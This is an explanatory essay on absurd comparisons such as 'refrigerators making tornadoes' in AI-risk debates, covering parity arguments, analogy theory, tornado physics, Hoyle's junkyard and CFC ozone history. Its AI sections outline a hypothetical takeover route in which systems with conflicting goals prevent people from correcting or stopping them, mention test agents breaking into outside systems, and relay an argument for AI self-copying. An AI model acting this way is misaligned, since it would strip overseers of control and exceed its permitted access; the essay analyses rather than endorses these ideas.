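# Absurd comparisons in arguments about AI risk: refrigerators, tornadoes and when an analogy misleads

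## How an absurd comparison works as an argument

People who think fears of an AI catastrophe are baseless sometimes reply that one might as well worry about refrigerators making tornadoes. In their view, AI deserves no more alarm than a refrigerator, a useful household machine that nobody expects to affect the weather.

People usually give this answer to warnings about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Critics have also compared such warnings to worries about overpopulation on Mars and toasters that come to life. These are all absurd comparisons, arguments that a worry about one thing is as baseless as a worry about something ridiculous. The target is the thing people are arguing about, here usually AI, and the source is the thing they compare it with.

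Absurd comparisons are worth taking seriously as arguments, since philosophers have used them for nearly a thousand years, sometimes successfully. But one short sentence about refrigerators can express either of two arguments, which reach different conclusions and fail for different reasons. Speakers seldom say which one they mean.

### One remark, two arguments

Taken one way, the remark is an inductive analogy, an argument that the target probably has a further property because it resembles a source that has it:

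1. AI resembles a refrigerator in certain known respects: both are machines that people design, sell and can unplug.
2. Refrigerators do not cause catastrophes.
3. Therefore AI probably will not cause a catastrophe.

This is the usual form of an argument from analogy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets it out. The premises give the conclusion some support but don't make it certain, and how much support they give depends on how the resemblances relate to the property in question.

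Taken the other way, the remark is a parity argument, an argument that a piece of reasoning must be bad because the same reasoning would prove something absurd:

1. A certain piece of reasoning leads people to worry that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. The same reasoning would equally justify a worry that refrigerators will manufacture tornadoes.
3. Nobody has good reason to worry about that.
4. Therefore the reasoning gives nobody good reason to worry about AI.

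The conclusion here is about the reasoning and leaves open what AI will do. Someone could accept all four lines and still think AI is dangerous for other reasons. AI also doesn't have to resemble a refrigerator for the argument to succeed. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a case where different things share the same system of relations, whether or not the things themselves are alike. In a parity argument, those relations are the ones between premises and conclusion. So "But AI is nothing like a refrigerator" is a fair reply to the inductive analogy, but it doesn't by itself answer the parity argument.

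The most famous parity argument comes from an exchange between two eleventh-century monks, in Gaunilo's *In Behalf of the Fool* and Anselm's reply to it. Anselm had offered a proof of God's existence aimed at the "fool" who denies it. He defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. Even the fool understands those words, he argued, so the being exists at least in the fool's understanding. But existing in reality as well is greater than existing in the understanding alone. If the being existed only in the understanding, one could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality.

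Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, answered on the fool's behalf. People tell, he wrote, of a lost island somewhere in the ocean, richer and more excellent than every inhabited country. Suppose someone went on to prove that it exists:

1. Whoever hears the island described understands the description, so the island exists in the understanding.
2. It is more excellent to exist in reality as well than to exist in the understanding alone.
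3. If the island did not exist in reality, any land that does exist would be more excellent than it, and it would not be the most excellent of lands after all.
4. Therefore the island exists.

Gaunilo said that if a man offered him this proof of the island, he would think the man was joking, or else would not know which of them was the greater fool, the man for offering it or himself for accepting it. Each step of the proof copies a step of Anselm's. If these steps cannot prove that the island exists, they cannot prove that God exists either.

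Gaunilo rejected a proof of God's existence but still believed in God, and Anselm's reply addressed him as a Catholic speaking for the fool. The philosopher André Juthe (2008), in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, states the general rule that the method refutes an argument but not its thesis, which can still be supported or attacked by other means. The method also doesn't have to identify the argument's flaw. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* recounts, Bertrand Russell remarked that it is much easier to feel sure that proofs of this family are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. Kant's well-known diagnosis, that they wrongly treat existence as a real predicate, came some seven hundred years after Gaunilo's island comparison.

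According to Juthe, the strength of a parity argument depends on how clearly the two arguments are parallel, how clearly the absurd argument's premises are true, and how clearly its conclusion is false. In his example, someone argues that there are probably no moral principles because even rational people disagree about what they are. An opponent replies that people also disagree about the exact heights of mountains, yet nobody infers that mountains have no height. The premises about mountains are clearly true and the conclusion is clearly false, so the only doubt is whether the two cases are parallel.

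Absurd comparisons in public debate tend to resemble an example in Govier's *Logical Analogies* (1985), taken from a dispute over marijuana. The essayist Norman Podhoretz had argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because nearly all heroin addicts had begun by smoking marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts had begun by drinking water, often at an early age, so water must also lead to heroin and be a dangerous drug. On Govier's analysis, the core of Podhoretz's argument is a step from correlation to cause, which Heidelberger's reply repeats with water in place of marijuana.

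The water comparison is a very good parity argument, because it removes one reason for thinking that marijuana leads to heroin. It is no evidence that marijuana is safe. It would be silly as an inductive analogy: marijuana resembles water, water is harmless, so marijuana is harmless.

### What makes an inductive analogy strong

The strength of an inductive analogy depends on whether the resemblances help explain the feature being inferred, not on how many there are. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. Twice as many resemblances of this kind would not have strengthened his argument, because none of them comes close to explaining why Earth has life.

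A resemblance can even count against the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is frozen too, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the ancient planet was more likely to support it despite being less like Antarctica.

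The economist John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1921, called the known similarities between the source and target of an analogy the positive analogy, and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the source that the target may or may not share, and the argument's conclusion always concerns one or more of these features. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such features in a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. For example, in 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds structurally similar to morphine, hoping they would relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine.

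| Feature | Morphine (source) | Meperidine (target) | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical structure | Morphine's own | Similar to morphine's | Positive |
| S-shaped tail in mice | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Origin | Opium poppy | Laboratory | Negative |
| Relieves pain | Yes | Unknown in 1934 | Neutral |

Each row shows how alike the two drugs are, but Hesse's more important point is about the columns. Her causal condition requires that the source's features be linked as cause and effect, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of links hold in the target. Morphine meets the first requirement because the tail and the pain relief are both effects of one drug. On the second, Schaumann knew of nothing that would stop a compound with a similar structure, which already produced one of the effects, from producing the other.

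The condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He knew that pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, and he predicted that it would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he had no causal theory connecting the twelve properties with this attraction, only a strong correlation.

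Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps Hesse's insight but loosens the requirement. Its first condition, prior association, requires whoever draws the analogy to state how the shared features are linked, within the source, to the further feature that the argument carries over. The link may be causal, but it may also be a correlation or a mathematical proof. The second condition, potential for generalization, requires a reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

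For Schaumann's drug, the link is that something about the morphine molecule produces both effects in the animal. Stating this link shows which differences matter. One drug comes from a poppy and the other from a laboratory, but this difference is irrelevant because the link depends on the molecule, not its source. If meperidine had curled the tail in some unrelated way, say by irritating the skin, the analogy would have failed, however many other rows of the table matched. The analogy gave Schaumann a reason to test whether meperidine relieves pain, which is about as much as most good analogies do. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it is an effective painkiller.

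An absurd comparison, taken as an inductive analogy, needs more support than Schaumann's analogy did. Schaumann needed to show only that a drug was worth a closer look, and a weaker conclusion takes less to support. The person who brings up refrigerators wants to show that a worry doesn't merit further investigation.

A second difficulty is that the property carried over is an absence. To satisfy Bartha, the speaker has to explain why refrigerators never produce tornadoes, and then give a reason to think that AI is the same in that respect. It isn't enough that people design, sell and unplug refrigerators, because people design and sell explosives too.

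### Three assumptions about cause and effect

People who compare dangers rely on beliefs about what can cause what. Three such beliefs recur in absurd comparisons, usually unstated. Each is a belief either that one event is causally independent of another or that two things work the same way.

An absurd comparison can be used to argue that a system has no route to the harm people fear, where a route is a chain of causes with each link stated. Suppose a decorator leaves a heap of rags soaked in linseed oil in a shed. A neighbour warns him that they may catch fire by themselves, and he answers that he might as well worry about his bath towels. He is wrong because linseed oil gives off heat as it reacts with the air, the heap holds the heat in, the warmer oil reacts faster, and the rags can eventually ignite. The towels have no such chain, so their harmlessness is not evidence about the rags,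 though the comparison sounds sensible to anyone who knows no chemistry. The neighbour should also explain the danger, because if she cannot name a single link, she has given the decorator little reason to go out to the shed.

An analogy also assumes that the source and target share the relevant mechanism, which is the feature that makes the conclusion true of the source. "The ice on the pond has carried skaters all week, so the ice on the river will carry them" makes this assumption. The pond ice holds skaters because it is thick enough, and ice tends to grow thicker over still water than over a current, so the river ice may be too thin even if it looks exactly the same.

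The last assumption matters when people compare numbers: that the harms are independent. Harms are independent when one of them does not make the next more likely, so that totals stay close to their average. Take a town of 1,000 houses in which each house has a 1 in 100 chance of a burst pipe in any year. The town should expect

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

burst pipes a year. One burst pipe does nothing to the neighbours' plumbing, so the actual number will wander a little around ten and very rarely pass twenty. Now let the houses be timber and stand wall to wall, and suppose, to keep the sum simple, that in any year there is a 1 in 100 chance of a fire that spreads from house to house until all 1,000 have burned. The average is again

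0.01 × 1,000 = 10

houses a year. But in a typical century ninety-nine years pass without loss and in the hundredth there is no town. A councillor who argues that fire destroys no more houses than burst pipes damage, and so needs no more planning, has the right average. He has assumed independence, and for fire that is false.

An inductive analogy always needs a shared mechanism. Arguments from death tolls or accident rates need the events to be independent, and usually need some other condition to hold as well. The lack of a route to catastrophe matters in both inductive analogies and parity arguments. A speaker using an inductive analogy is often trying to show that there is no such route. A parity argument claims that two pieces of reasoning are the same, so it fails if the people who worry about AI have described a route and nothing in the absurd case corresponds to it.

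### What defeats each form

A relevant difference defeats an inductive analogy. Any two things differ somehow, so we need a way to tell which differences are relevant. Hesse proposed that an analogy fails once we find that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source. Physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid, and on her view the comparison became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. The usual objection to her rule is that nothing is essential in general. Whether a difference matters depends on the particular conclusion, which is one more reason to state the link first, as Bartha asks.

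A critic who points out such a difference undermines the argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false. A skater who learns about the current loses his reason for thinking that the river ice will hold, but he hasn't learned that it will break.

A parity argument needs a different reply. In *By Parity of Reasoning*, John Woods and Brent Hudak (1989) describe it as an argument about arguments, which holds that two of them share a structure and so are either both good or both bad. A difference between the two matters only if it affects whether the conclusion follows, so the reply has to identify a premise in the original argument that the absurd one lacks. Podhoretz could have tried to show that people who smoke marijuana go on to heroin much more often than people who do not. The same comparison can't be made for water, because everyone drinks it. If Podhoretz had added that premise,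 Heidelberger's reply would no longer work against the argument, and the dispute would be about whether the premise was true and whether something else explained the pattern.

Parity arguments quite often end up improving the argument they attack, and the comparison with mountains is another example. Juthe expects the objection that independent observers can verify that a mountain exists, whereas nobody can verify an abstract principle in that way. If the objection is sound, the sceptic about morality now has a better argument, based on both disagreement and the lack of any way to check.

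Anselm also defended his argument this way, claiming that the supreme being is a special case. He promised to find the lost island and hand it over, "not to be lost again", to anyone who could apply his reasoning to something other than the greatest conceivable being. He argued that we can conceive of anything that does not exist as having a beginning, and can think of anything with parts as dissolved. We cannot think of the greatest conceivable being in either way, though presumably we can think of an island in both. Gaunilo had also made the parallel looser than necessary, since an island more excellent than all other lands is not the same as an island than which no greater can be conceived. Alvin Plantinga, a twentieth-century philosopher, later added that the idea of a greatest conceivable island may not make sense, because any island, however rich, could be richer.

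These replies show that the island is an imperfect copy, but Anselm's proof could still be unsound. The proof now depends entirely on what he says about the special case, and a critic can doubt that directly.

People can also misuse this defence. Juthe observes that in a heated exchange they will seize on any difference and say the two things can't be compared. He gives the example of a Swedish newspaper that argued against a plan for more internet surveillance by asking readers why they lock the lavatory door. A supporter of the plan can always reply that a lavatory is not the internet. Juthe advises using the comparison against the supporter's underlying claim that people with nothing to hide should not mind being watched. The lavatory door is a counterexample to that claim, so the supporter must either give it up or state an amended version.

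People often state the worry about AI as loosely as the claim about having nothing to hide. Woods and Hudak point out that the argument under attack in such disputes is frequently half expressed, and that someone has to reconstruct it before anyone can tell whether the comparison fits. If the reconstructed argument is only that AI is a powerful new technology and might therefore destroy us, many absurd cases will match it, and the parity argument applies. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines a more definite version. Its first premise is that any given AI system of superhuman ability is likely to be goal-directed (to act so as to bring about particular outcomes), partly because such behaviour would be worth money to its makers. The premise may still be false, and Grace wrote the outline to list the holes she saw in the argument. But nobody believes the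 premise about refrigerators, so a critic who wants to show that it is false has to discuss AI itself.

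## Refrigerators and tornadoes

The refrigerator comparison is a stock example with no known author. It persuades people because they are completely sure that refrigerators do not make tornadoes, though most have probably never thought about why. The reasons matter because anyone who makes the comparison claims to be about as sure about AI.

### Why a refrigerator cannot make a tornado

A refrigerator is a heat pump, a machine that uses work to move heat from a colder place to a warmer one. Liquid refrigerant passes through a narrow valve into low-pressure pipes around the food compartment, where it evaporates and absorbs heat. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the kitchen. The vapour flows through coils at the back, where it releases heat into the room and turns back into liquid. The electricity that drives the compressor also ends up as heat, so the kitchen as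 a whole gets slightly warmer.

Most strong tornadoes come from rotating thunderstorms, which need unstable air and wind shear. Air is unstable when a warm, moist layer lies near the ground with much colder air above it, so that air which starts to rise stays warmer than its surroundings and keeps rising. Wind shear is a change in the wind's speed or direction with height, and it sets the air rolling around a horizontal axis. The rising air tips this roll upright, and the storm begins to turn. Most rotating storms don't produce tornadoes. A tornado forms if the storm then draws in rotating air near the ground and stretches it into a narrow column, which spins faster as it narrows, like a skater pulling in her arms.

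A refrigerator provides none of this. It releases a little warm air into a closed room, with no deep layer of moist air, no shear and no storm. (Refrigerators have done harm far from the kitchen, because gases that leaked from older models damaged the ozone layer, but that happened through chemistry and had nothing to do with wind.)

It would be natural to suppose that a refrigerator is just too weak. A household model uses roughly 400 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which is

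400 × 3.6 million = 1.44 billion joules.

For a small tornado, take a column of air 100 metres across and a kilometre tall, all of it moving at 50 metres per second. Its volume is about 7.9 million cubic metres and its mass about 9.4 million kilograms, so its energy of motion is

½ × 9.4 million × 50² ≈ 12 billion joules.

One refrigerator uses that much energy in about eight years. A column ten times as wide and moving twice as fast has 400 times the energy, but a city with a million refrigerators uses enough electricity each year for about 300 tornadoes of that size. These figures are rough and ignore the energy that a real tornado keeps losing to friction. Even so, energy is clearly not the main obstacle. The energy lacks organisation, because the refrigerators release it as faint warmth in a million separate kitchens and nothing gathers it into a single mass of air turning in one direction.

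So pointing out that AI uses much more electricity than a refrigerator is a poor reply to the comparison, because having a lot of energy doesn't by itself give a system a way to cause harm.

### Influencing a tornado and producing one

Strictly speaking, a refrigerator might affect a tornado. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz was rerunning a weather simulation and, as a shortcut, typed .506 where the computer had held .506127. The second run produced completely different weather. Popik's *Does the flap of a butterfly’s wings in Brazil set off a tornado in Texas?* recounts the story in a history of that question, which became the subtitle of Lorenz's best-known talk. Lorenz said a colleague, Philip Merilees, made up the title after Lorenz failed to supply one.

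Lorenz's 1972 talk, *Predictability*, began with two propositions. If one flap of a butterfly's wings can help to bring about a tornado, so can every other flap, the flaps of millions of other butterflies, and everything that larger creatures do, including people. And if a flap can help to bring about a tornado, it can equally well help to prevent one. He proposed that over the years such disturbances make tornadoes neither more nor less frequent, and at most change the order in which weather events happen. People now tend to use the butterfly to make a different point, that tiny events have outsize importance, as a character does in the 1990 film *Havana*, an example given in American Scientist's *Understanding the Butterfly Effect* (2017).

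His evidence came mostly from running a simulation twice from slightly different starting points. Small differences in the broad pattern of the weather doubled in about three days, and those in fine detail, such as the positions of single clouds, doubled within hours. He thought, less confidently, that the fine differences would begin to disturb the broad pattern after a day or so. The flap creates a growing difference between the weather that follows it and the weather that would have followed without it, but the puff of air itself doesn't swell into a gale.

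Lorenz left open whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He was confident that the atmosphere is unstable, but he thought a disturbance might not be able to cross the equator. He also mentioned an unconfirmed hypothesis that the influence of a butterfly's wings spreads in turbulent air but not in calm air. If so, a similar disturbance in most kitchens, where the air is calm, would presumably not spread.

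Even if refrigerators do have this kind of influence, a region that would have had twenty tornadoes next year might instead have twenty different ones, on other days and in other places. That would give nobody a reason to unplug a refrigerator. For someone deciding whether to worry, refrigerators produce tornadoes only if they make tornadoes more frequent.

The same distinction applies to warnings about AI, which need some reason to think that AI makes catastrophe more likely on balance. If the only reason to think AI might lead to human extinction is that the world is complicated and small causes can have enormous effects, then AI might just as well prevent an extinction that would otherwise have happened.

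### Hoyle's junkyard

People can be sure that refrigerators don't lead to tornadoes because the physics of both is well understood. Judging that no route exists is riskier when the process in between is unfamiliar. The astronomer Fred Hoyle famously made such a judgement about the origin of life, and defended it with an absurd comparison. He said the idea that life arose by a random shuffling of molecules is as ridiculous as the idea that a tornado in a junkyard might assemble a Boeing 747. His collaborator Chandra Wickramasinghe (1981) quoted the line in a letter to *The Times* that December.

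The reasoning behind it is in an essay from the same year. Hoyle (1981), in *The Universe*, considered enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living cells. A typical enzyme is a chain of about 200 links, with 20 possible amino acids for each link, so the number of possible chains is

20²⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁶⁰,

and nearly all of them would be useless to a cell. Life needs some 2,000 different enzymes. Nobody, he wrote, would advise the chemical company DuPont to develop products by throwing chemicals at random into a pot, and it is even more ridiculous to suppose that nature made enzymes that way. He concluded that the origin of life was probably a deliberate act by some intelligence.

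The usual reply is that evolution doesn't work by single lucky draws. The biologist Richard Dawkins, in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), illustrated the point with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including the spaces. Each character can be any of 26 letters or a space. The number of possible strings is therefore

27²⁸ ≈ 10⁴⁰,

and a monkey typing 28 characters at random has about one chance in 10⁴⁰ of producing the line.

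If the monkey keeps every correct character and retypes only the others, each wrong character has a 1 in 27 chance of becoming right in each round, so it takes 27 rounds on average. The whole line is finished when the last of its 28 characters is right, which takes a little over 100 rounds on average. Dawkins's own program instead made many copies of a random string with occasional errors, chose the copy closest to the target, however slight the resemblance, and bred the next generation from it. This program could lose letters that were already correct. In one run it reached the line in 43 generations, each containing many strings.

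The calculation shows how much difference it makes to keep partial successes, but it is not a model of evolution. Ebon Musings, a website that defends evolution, lists four faults in the junkyard comparison, including that the end product is fixed in advance. Dawkins acknowledged that his program has the same fault, since living things do not evolve toward a distant target. For selection to accumulate small changes in nature, each change has to be useful when it occurs. Dawkins argued that they often are. Half an eye may not form a clear image, but it can be enough to detect a predator's movement.

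Hoyle had already rejected this sort of reply. In the essay he calls it "deceitful" to say that simple enzymes gradually became complex ones without explaining what in the environment caused the change. That was a fair demand, and Dawkins's calculation doesn't entirely meet it. Korthof (1999), in *A memorable misunderstanding*, points out that Hoyle's comparison concerned the origin of life, while many of the biologists who answered it were discussing the evolution of organisms that already reproduce. Dawkins accepts that selection could not begin until something could copy itself, and that this first step had to happen by chance.

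But Hoyle's numbers are the odds of making modern enzymes in one go, so they don't show that the first step was impossible. The first thing that copied itself may have been far simpler, and it need not have resembled what came later. Dawkins discusses a theory by the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith that the first replicators were mineral crystals, which organic molecules later displaced. Cairns-Smith compared the process to building a stone arch without mortar, one stone at a time. A builder can do this by laying the arch on a heap of stones and then taking the heap away. Someone who saw only the finished arch might conclude that it couldn't have been built in steps, because it won't stand until the last stone is in place.

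People can also wrongly conclude that no route exists because they haven't thought of one. *The Blind Watchmaker* gives the example of a bishop, Hugh Montefiore, who could not see why polar bears would have evolved white fur, since nothing hunts them. He had overlooked that the bears hunt seals, which would see a dark bear coming.

A refrigerator can't build up to a tornado in small steps. Its fan may stir up a small eddy in the kitchen, but friction soon stops it, and the next eddy starts from nothing because no process preserves partial progress. Hoyle's mistake doesn't show that AI has a route to catastrophe, since many things that people judge impossible really are impossible. But it suggests checking whether someone who makes such a judgement has considered a series of smaller steps or only a single leap.

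### From refrigerator to AI, feature by feature

People who take AI risk seriously usually reply to the comparison by listing ways AI differs from a refrigerator. As with morphine and meperidine in the previous section, a difference matters only if it affects the link between the thing and the harm. Five such differences come up often, and sceptics about AI risk can accept some of them without weakening their position much.

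| Feature | Refrigerator | AI system | Where sceptics tend to stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Holds one temperature | Works towards tasks that people set | Accept that it pursues tasks; dispute that it will have harmful aims of its own |
| Planning | None | Can break a task into steps and revise them | Accept some planning; dispute how far it extends |
| Access to other systems | A power socket | Whatever accounts, programs and machines people connect | Accept; dispute that people would lose control of it |
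| Copying | Needs a factory | People can copy the software | Accept; dispute that it would have a reason to copy itself |
| Human misuse | Very limited | Wide range of uses, some harmful | Accept; many consider it the main danger |

The difference in goals between refrigerators and AI systems is not entirely clear, because a refrigerator has a target temperature and acts when the compartment gets too warm. But it has only one way to reach that target and can't look for another. The dispute about AI concerns systems that can choose among many means, and whether they would come to pursue something their makers did not intend.

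AI systems' ability to plan has changed quickly. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote that GPT and similar language models lacked agency and persistence, but that both were coming. Companies now sell AI agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. A sceptic today would do better to argue that these systems plan badly in unfamiliar situations, or that good planning alone isn't dangerous.

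Access is hard to dispute, because people connect AI systems to email, databases and the web to make them useful, and in 2026 AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems. Whether people could always cut off that access remains in dispute.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten asked why an AI would ever want to reproduce, since animals have that drive only because their genes evolved to replicate. Another replied that a system able to pursue goals rationally would want to reproduce because this could improve its chances of achieving whatever goals it had. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on the features in the first two rows of the table. A sceptic who doubts that AI will have goals in the relevant sense has no reason to accept it, so copying shouldn't count as evidence separate from those features.

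Misuse requires no such assumption. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) is sceptical of the extinction warnings, but it also says that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology. A refrigerator gives its owner almost no power over anybody else. So even on a sceptical view the inductive analogy is weak, because AI differs from a refrigerator in a way that affects how much harm can come of it. The table can't show whether misuse could ever cause enough harm to count as an existential risk.

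### Worries with and without a route

Taken as a parity argument, the comparison works well against one kind of worry. Suppose someone argues as follows:

1. Nobody can rule out that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. If nobody can rule out a catastrophe, people should worry about it.
3. Therefore people should worry about AI.

The argument is no worse if we replace AI with refrigerators. Nobody can strictly prove that the world's refrigerators will not combine to produce a tornado. The example shows that the second premise would require us to worry about everything.

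Some people do argue from the possibility of harm without specifying a cause. The blogger lovre's *simple argument that ai poses danger* concludes that the change AI brings about could possibly be extremely bad for human flourishing, then asks what follows for someone who is agnostic about every specific source of risk. Its recommendations, such as peace, capable governments and a better understanding of the technology, are modest and would be sensible even if AI turned out to be harmless. The refrigerator comparison would be a stronger objection if the post had used the same premise to demand large sacrifices.

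Critics often complain that warnings about AI have no more content than this. *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, responds to a one-sentence public statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It describes many of the risks as "vague and speculative". In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard discusses a 2017 speech by Elon Musk and objects that the argument is "rarely spelled out in detail". He summarises it as the fear that a superintelligent AI will decide to keep humans as pets or exterminate them, which leaves out the steps leading to either outcome. A single sentence can't explain how AI would cause extinction, and a critic may fairly ask its signatories for an explanation. But by 2023 some people, including Grace, had written such explanations, so the complaint was true of many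 warnings but not all.

A simple version of a stated route might run like this:

1. Developers build AI systems that plan well and pursue goals over long periods.
2. Some of these systems have goals that conflict with what people want.
3. People give them wide access to computers, money and machinery.
4. When people try to correct or stop such a system, it is able to prevent them.
5. The result is human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

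Any of these links may be false. But refrigerators fail at the first one, so a critic can't rely on the comparison and has to dispute a specific link. ITIF makes a start when it describes some AI risks as quite manageable, a claim about AI that evidence could support or undermine. Another critic might dispute the second link by arguing that testing would reveal bad goals before a system had much power, or the fourth by arguing that people can always shut down the computers it runs on.

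One successful attack can do a lot of damage. Suppose, purely to show the arithmetic, that a worried person gives each link an 80 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all five hold is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. If a critic persuades her that the fourth link has only a 5 per cent chance, the total falls to

0.8⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.02,

or one in fifty. She may still think that one in fifty is too high for a catastrophe, and she may know of other routes. Somebody who deliberately gave an AI system a destructive task, for instance, would not need it to have developed a harmful goal by accident.

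## Two far-fetched claims that were checked: ozone loss and collider disasters

In 1974 two chemists claimed that a gas used in refrigerators and most spray cans would damage the ozone layer, more than 15 kilometres up. In 2008 a few people warned that a new particle collider near Geneva might destroy the Earth. Many people thought each claim was ridiculous, but the first turned out to be true and the second false. Nobody could have told which claim was correct from how silly it sounded. Scientists found out by setting out the steps that would lead to each harm and comparing them with measurements.

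### How a spray can reaches the ozone layer

Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. Around 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, could replace these refrigerants. Midgley demonstrated their safety by inhaling a lungful and using it to blow out a candle. CFCs don't burn and aren't poisonous, because they react with almost nothing, and manufacturers later also used them in spray cans and foams.

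In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock sailed across the Atlantic and found traces of a CFC in the air wherever he looked. He and his colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 1973 that such compounds presented "no conceivable hazard". This was a reasonable thing to think about a few dozen parts per trillion of a gas that reacts with nothing. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gas eventually went, and his new colleague Mario Molina set out to trace it. They published this answer in June 1974:

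1. CFCs don't dissolve in rain, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They stay in the air for 40 to 150 years, long enough for winds to carry them into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is.
2. High in the stratosphere they meet ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground, because the oxygen and ozone above us absorb it. This light knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule:

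   CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl

3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone:

   Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own:

   ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding the last two reactions together gives

O₃ + O → 2 O₂,

so the ozone is gone and the chlorine atom is free to start again. Chemists call a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up a catalyst. One chlorine atom can destroy something like 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound.

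It is easy to overlook that chlorine acts as a catalyst, which means one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. In 1974 factories made somewhat under a million tonnes of the two main CFCs, while the atmosphere holds about 3 billion tonnes of ozone. If each chlorine atom destroyed only one ozone molecule, the loss would be trivial. Sunlight also constantly makes new ozone, so the total falls only when something speeds up its removal, as a catalyst does.

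An inductive analogy could also have misled people into thinking that CFCs, being harmless in a refrigerator, in a spray can and in Midgley's lungs, were probably harmless everywhere. CFCs are harmless in those places because they are so stable, and their stability also allows them to survive the journey up to the stratosphere.

### Dismissals, and a fair objection

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, told a congressional hearing in December 1974 that the hypothesis was speculative and that no experimental evidence supported it. The company also promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* speculated that Rowland was working for the KGB.

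DuPont's objection was reasonable. Molina and Rowland had used laboratory chemistry and estimates of how air moves to work out how CFCs could destroy ozone, but nobody had yet detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. Measurements could test their proposal. Chlorine monoxide would be present there in quantity only if something was supplying chlorine, so finding it would support the proposed mechanism, and failing to find it would count heavily against it. Balloon instruments detected it in 1976. The US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the basic mechanism the same year, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans.

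The amount of damage was much less certain. In 1976 the Academy estimated continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the world's ozone. Its estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979 and fell to between 2 and 4 per cent by 1984, as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. A sceptic in 1984 could accept every step of the mechanism and still think the danger was modest.

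### The Antarctic hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone measurements from the Halley Bay station. The October average there had fallen from around 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984. A reading of 100 units means that the ozone overhead would form a layer one millimetre thick if compressed to ground-level pressure. A NASA satellite had recorded similar values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors because they were so low.

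Nobody had predicted the ozone hole. Molina and Rowland's cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the part of the polar stratosphere where the ozone was disappearing, so it couldn't explain the hole on its own. Some scientists proposed that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others that an active sun had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. In 1986, Susan Solomon and her colleagues suggested that chlorine was the cause. They proposed that reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds, which form only in extreme cold, convert stable chlorine compounds into ones that sunlight can break apart when it returns in spring.

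These explanations predicted different conditions inside the hole. Rising air would bring little chlorine monoxide, the solar explanation required high levels of nitrogen oxides, and Solomon's required a lot of chlorine monoxide and low levels of nitrogen oxides. In August and September 1987, NASA flew research aircraft into the hole from Punta Arenas in Chile. It found chlorine monoxide at more than a hundred times its normal level, low levels of nitrogen oxides, and ozone that dropped sharply where the chlorine monoxide rose. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, still explains the hole as Solomon did. In its account, the polar vortex, a ring of wind around Antarctica, traps the cold air in which the clouds form.

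The 1974 claim correctly identified the cause of ozone loss, but it missed the reactions that did the most damage. This matters when someone defends or attacks a stated route to harm, because a missing step can make the danger smaller or larger than the route suggests. Here, the missing reactions made the danger larger.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts these chemicals, on 16 September 1987, while the aircraft were still flying. It originally required countries only to halve their use of CFCs, but later amendments required a phase-out. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence didn't show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

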